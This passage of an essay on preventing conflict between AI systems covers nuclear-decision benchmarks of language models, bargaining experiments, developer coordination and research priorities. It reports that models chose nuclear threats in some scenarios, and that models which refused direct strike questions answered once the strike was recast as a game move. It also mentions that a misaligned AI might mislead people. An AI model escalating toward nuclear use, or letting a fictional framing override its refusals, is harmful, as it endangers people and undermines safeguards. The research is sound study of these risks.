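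Panda and Reddie conclude that such games are evidence about language models rather than about human crises. That is a weaker objection when the question is how AIs would behave. But their explanation suggests that the aggression may come from the models' training texts, and that different texts could reduce it.

### The same question in Japanese

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested nuclear decisions on a much larger scale. It put questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the half of the scenarios that concerned escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9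 per cent, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all.

These rates are much lower than Payne's games might suggest, but the study's setup differs from his. Each answer was a single recommendation, with no opponent to respond and no series of moves that could escalate. The options were different levels of escalation or none, and did not include a negotiated settlement.

The researchers asked each question five times, reordering the options each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the researchers told them that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option. A government that tested a model once could easily misjudge how it would behave the next time.

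Even the language of the prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models advised a country with nuclear weapons in a contest against one without them. A launch would win the game, and the other side could not retaliate. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when the prompt was in Japanese instead of English. Changing the language does not change a model's ability to work out the best move that much, so the difference looks like an effect of the prompt rather than of cooperative skill.

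### Imaginary stakes

The Japanese experiment used a fictional board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. They were willing to play once the strike was a move in a game. An AI that launches missiles in a game might therefore refuse to launch real ones, in which case the simulations exaggerate the danger. But a military could train its AI not to refuse, and an AI that had learned to treat war as a game might not recognise that a war was real.

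The encouraging results are also weaker evidence because the stakes were imaginary or small. A model that accepts a poor price for a chair loses nothing that matters to it, and nobody replaces it with a tougher negotiator. In Project Deal, colleagues were trading snowboards and ping-pong balls in a market that Anthropic had not made especially competitive. None of the bargaining experiments involved the conditions that make war between capable agents most likely in theory, such as a rapid shift in power, an advantage from striking first or an irrevocable threat. We therefore can't infer from high rates of agreement over supply contracts how often AIs would agree when one of them expected to be much weaker next year.

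Rare failures are also hard to measure. If all 21 of Payne's games had ended peacefully, the true chance of war per game could still have been as high as 13 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The agents in Liang and Xu's study failed to agree about once in 90 negotiations. If two AIs failed that rarely in the dispute over the strait, where war wastes 20, the states would lose only about 0.2 on average. The same rate would be intolerable if failure meant nuclear war. Even 9,840 negotiations without a failure would show only that the rate was probably below 0.03 per cent in disputes like those tested.

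## Can conflict prevention be left to alignment research and later AIs?

Even a small chance of war between nuclear-armed AIs may justify a lot of effort to prevent it, but people may not have to make that effort now. If alignment succeeds, later AIs could research how to prevent such a war, probably faster and better than people could. The case against waiting is that a war could break out before those AIs finish the work, or that earlier AIs could make choices that leave no good options.

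### Handing over the research

Suppose a group of researchers would need twenty years to work out how rival AIs should handle threats. If faithful AI assistants could do the same research fifty times faster, they would need about five months. Five years of human work beforehand would save the assistants little more than a month.

Carl Shulman made this kind of argument against Critch in their 2021 discussion. He doubted that technical research on training several AIs together would help much, because AIs aligned with their principals could do that research once they were smart enough. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI. Christiano was also sceptical of most of the technical work on coordination that Critch recommended, and thought alignment research was the easiest way to make progress.

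In another online discussion, a commenter argued that a superintelligence wouldn't need humans to tell it the best bargaining mathematics. The reply was that these AIs will probably be successors of today's language models, not ideal reasoners. They may bargain the way they were trained to, without ever reflecting on it. Developers could still influence that training, but only until they settled what the AIs would learn from.

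DiGiovanni plans to hand over some of the research on safe Pareto improvements to AIs. The main difficulty is knowing which tasks to trust them with, since a mistaken argument about how rivals will respond can look convincing and take a long time to check. His group is building a benchmark that would test, for example, whether a model can find errors in theoretical claims or tell a serious objection from one that only sounds plausible. He is less worried about deliberate sabotage, because a misaligned AI might mislead people about alignment but has no clear reason to mislead them about a remedy that would also benefit it.

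Clifton and colleagues accept that the prospect of AI assistants should change what people study now. They would postpone less urgent questions, and concentrate on how to use aligned AIs safely when there is a risk of conflict. For example, people need to work out soon whether the AI guarding the strait may make irrevocable threats, but can probably leave until later how to divide the resources of distant galaxies. One of their proposals is a manual for the people who oversee aligned AIs, which might include instructions to forbid some kinds of reasoning, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences.

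### Which abilities arrive first?

An AI may be able to start a war before it can use the methods researchers have proposed for avoiding one. Starting a war requires control of weapons, while those methods may also require the AI to inspect its rival, prove things about itself, or help build a successor that both sides trust.

Suppose governments put AIs in charge of their missiles four years before rivals can inspect those AIs, and each of those years carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophic war. The total risk is about 8 per cent. Research that made inspection possible a year sooner would cut it to about 6 per cent. If rivals could already inspect the AIs by the time governments put them in charge, the same research would not change this risk.

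Dafoe makes a similar case for working on cooperative skill early, even though other progress will produce some of it anyway. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compared it with alignment, where researchers who cared about safety helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback. He guesses that commercial demand might have produced the method about two years later without them. Two years could matter a great deal if they fell between the missiles and the inspections.

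Competition can stop rivals from building AIs that they can inspect. Suppose A and B cannot inspect each other's AIs, and this creates a 25 per cent chance of war over the strait. Each side could pause for a year to build an AI that its rival can inspect. But if only one side pauses, its chance of winning a war falls by 20 percentage points. For simplicity, a one-sided pause always ends in a peaceful settlement. If the two sides avoid war, they split the gain from peace equally.

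| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 60, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **A carries on** | 80, 20 | 57.5, 37.5 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, because each side does better by carrying on whether or not the other pauses, although both would gain 2.5 if both paused. The AIs can't escape it by using programs that read each other, because they don't yet have that ability. As Dafoe argues, a new technology only creates an option, and military and economic competition forces people to take it.

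Shulman replied that the few governments he had in mind could slow down, because they could give up a lot and still stay ahead of smaller actors. He added that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them. An agreement to slow down would require each government to check that the others had paused, which is easier than determining an AI's intentions. This is a good reason to work on treaties and verification, but a weaker reason to leave the whole problem to later AIs, because they would arrive after the slowdown had to begin.

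### Choices that later AIs inherit

An early AI could also create a dispute that a later, wiser one can't undo. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a disputed resource, and each needs some time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in their demands before either learns that the demands are incompatible, and better bargaining theory would then come too late. Clifton and colleagues also worry that developers might settle on a type of AI that can never show a rival what it would do.

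Greater intelligence may not correct some early attitudes either. For example, one AI may consider only what its action will cause, while another also treats its choice as evidence of what a similar AI will choose. Each would use its own rule to decide whether to change that rule, so two very capable AIs could both keep their rules and continue to disagree. DiGiovanni thinks the attitudes of early AIs and their developers could therefore affect whether later AIs want safe Pareto improvements, even if nobody has locked anything in. But he considers this question less urgent than others and hopes that AI assistants can work on it.

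DiGiovanni prioritizes ways of keeping options open that take little effort. His group wants to draw up a checklist of warning signs for developers, and suggests that AI companies put good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in their training data. These measures take so little effort that they could be worthwhile even if later AIs would probably have managed without them. However, they would do little about a commitment race, and he says he may drop the checklist if most of the danger turns out to come from such races.

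### Could developers agree more easily than their AIs?

AIs with different standards of fairness may be unable to agree on a common one, because each option favours one of them. Stefan Torges argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's paper on coordination that developers could more easily agree on a standard, because they can see that a war would be terrible but, unlike the AIs, can't tell which standard will favour them.

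The dispute between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky standards shows how this could work. When the law kept B's share of the strait to 40 or less, A got 60 under Nash and 63.3 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. If the law instead kept A's share to 60 or less, A would still get 60 under Nash but only 56.7 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. AIs that already knew which law applied might fight a war over that difference of 3.3. Developers who thought the two laws equally likely would expect 60 for A and 40 for B under either standard, so they would have nothing to argue about and could pick one by tossing a coin.

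Torges gives other reasons to expect people to do better. Most people fear a disaster more than they value a slightly better deal, and negotiators who don't know the best terms they could get are less likely to hold out for them.

Developers could make their separate AIs compatible, for instance by agreeing on training rewards, negotiating procedures or the instructions given to human trainers. Or they could build one AI together, which would leave no rival AIs to bargain. Torges prefers the joint system but suspects that developers will find compatible features easier. Rivals often agree on technical standards, but Torges knew of no case in which they had merged their projects to solve a coordination problem. Countries joined projects such as the physics laboratory CERN mainly to share costs.

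Developers may still fail to agree on a standard. If one developer chooses first and the others can see its choice, they should adopt the same standard, because a mismatch would hurt them too. But in a close race, each may have to choose before seeing what the others have chosen. In Torges's simple model, coordination is close to guaranteed only when one developer has a clear lead, and that developer might not have any serious rivals to coordinate with.

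The AIs also have to remain compatible after their developers learn more. If A's developer learns that the law will limit B's share, it has a reason to retrain its AI to demand 63.3. An agreement made before the developers have such information therefore needs to be hard to undo, which is also what makes other early commitments dangerous.

### Deals that disappear with waiting

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses this tension. Some agreements work like insurance, in that the parties have to make them before they know how things will turn out. The world could lose the chance to make these deals if it puts off lasting agreements until it understands AI and its own values better, as many people think it should.

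In Forethought's example, the United States and China each have a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage through AI. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both value resources on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. Each side therefore values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. If they agree in advance to share equally, each gets 5,000.

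| Chance that the United States wins | Least it would accept | Would both sides accept an equal split? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | Yes |
| 90% | about 4,000 | Yes |
| 95% | about 6,300 | No |
| 100% | 10,000 | No |

If the two governments wait for superintelligent AIs to negotiate for them, those AIs may already know which side will win. If China is expected to lose, its AI could have nothing to offer in a deal, however well it negotiates.

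An early deal would need to hold even if one side later found that it could take everything. Forethought suggests that the two powers grow in step, so that neither could gain a decisive lead through a single breach and each could punish small ones. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had a similar logic, limiting defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. Forethought considers such deals between major powers the most promising of those it examines but also the least tractable, and warns that rash agreements could do a lot of harm when the stakes are this high. The case for preparing ways to make and enforce deals is therefore stronger than the case for signing one now.

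### How better cooperation could do harm

Research on cooperation could make the world worse. Better commitment technology makes treaties possible, but it also makes threats believable, and the threats could come first. DiGiovanni therefore wants faster progress on cooperative commitments in particular. He favours safe Pareto improvements partly because they are meant to leave each side's demands unchanged. Raising an AI's demands could cause clashes, and lowering them could make it easy to exploit.

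Even so, training an AI to favour safe Pareto improvements might unintentionally change its other behaviour. For this reason, DiGiovanni's group looks for narrow, clear mistakes, such as a model wrongly saying that a proposal is one of these improvements, and does not try to change the model's general bargaining style. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* included a separate project on when interventions can be relied on to help.

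Dafoe is more concerned about the parties an agreement leaves out, a problem Rob Wiblin compared to two wolves and a sheep voting on what to have for lunch. Suppose the AIs of A and B agree to close the strait to a third state, C. A and B each gain 10 and C loses 50. The three states together lose 30, but a benchmark that measured only how well A and B's AIs cooperated would count this as a success.

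People could be in C's position, like the owners in Yudkowsky's example who ask one AI to check another's design. Tests of cooperative skill should therefore include cases where the right behaviour is to refuse to cooperate.

Dafoe's programme also covers cooperation among people, where these risks may be easier to manage. He described a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine, which summarises the views of people who disagree about a policy and drafts a statement they can all accept. It did better than the study's human mediators at finding common ground. Tools like this could help developers and governments with the early coordination that Shulman thinks is most important.

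### Where would another researcher help most?

Critch argued for working on conflict mainly because it was neglected. Technology companies already want their AIs to do what they ask, so they will spend heavily on alignment whether or not one more researcher joins. No company has the same motive to make rival AIs cooperate well. Critch thought newcomers worried about human extinction would do more good by working on how several AIs and their principals interact, but did not want current alignment researchers to change fields.

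Christiano replied that alignment was neglected too. Few people were working on it at the time, early work can have a large influence on a young field, and a field is hard to expand quickly when a problem becomes urgent. He also expected customers to be fairly happy with misaligned AIs that seemed to do a good job, so commercial pressure might not make AI safe. His points about early work apply equally to conflict, unless aligned AIs will be available in time to do that work.

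Nobody knows the numbers needed to weigh how neglected conflict prevention is against the size of the risk. Suppose that doubling the number of people who work on alignment would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that a tenth as many people work on conflict prevention. One more person would then increase the size of the conflict prevention field by ten times the percentage that they would increase the alignment field. If each doubling of a field lowers the chance of catastrophe by about the same amount as the previous doubling, that person should choose conflict prevention only if doubling that field would lower the chance by more than 0.2 points.

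Suppose that doubling the work on conflict would prevent a tenth of the wars that come before AIs can do the research themselves. It would also prevent a tenth of the later ones, but the AIs would have prevented 95 per cent of those anyway.

| Share of the war risk that comes early | Reduction if the total risk is 2% | Reduction if the total risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.03 points | 0.15 points |
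| **50%** | 0.11 points | 0.53 points |
| **90%** | 0.18 points | 0.91 points |

If the total risk is 2 per cent, alignment research is the better choice in every row. If it is 10 per cent, work on preventing conflict is better unless nearly all of the risk comes late. If present work on preventing conflict carried over poorly to future AIs and prevented only a fiftieth of early wars, alignment research would be better in every row.

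The published estimates are too rough to settle the question. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* puts the chance that several powerful AIs emerge at about the same time at around 90 per cent. Its guess is that outcomes with extreme suffering on a vast scale, mostly through conflict between AIs, are 1 to 10 per cent as likely as that. It gives an overall range of 0.1 to 10 per cent, a hundredfold spread. It also estimates that about a tenth as many people work on these outcomes as on alignment.

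How much priority conflict prevention deserves depends on values as well as probabilities. The same author would accept a second of extreme suffering only in return for something like ten years of extreme bliss. Someone with that view may put conflict prevention first even at the bottom of the range, because a war between AIs could be worse than extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is about as bad as things can get has less reason to prioritize preventing conflict.

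The organisations that work on conflict still think it needs attention. One of the Center on Long-Term Risk's two research programmes aims to get AIs to use safe Pareto improvements (*Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*), and the Center has drafted plans for that programme for 2027. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) included a March seminar on the same subject. Dafoe, who co-founded the foundation and directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 for early work. But organisations rarely say that their own work has become unnecessary, so their continued interest is only weak evidence that it is still worth doing.

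It would be more informative to learn how well present work applies to later AIs. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how much researchers can learn about later models by studying today's. If his group learns less from his tests than he hopes, he plans to put more effort into theory and into preparing to hand the research to AIs.
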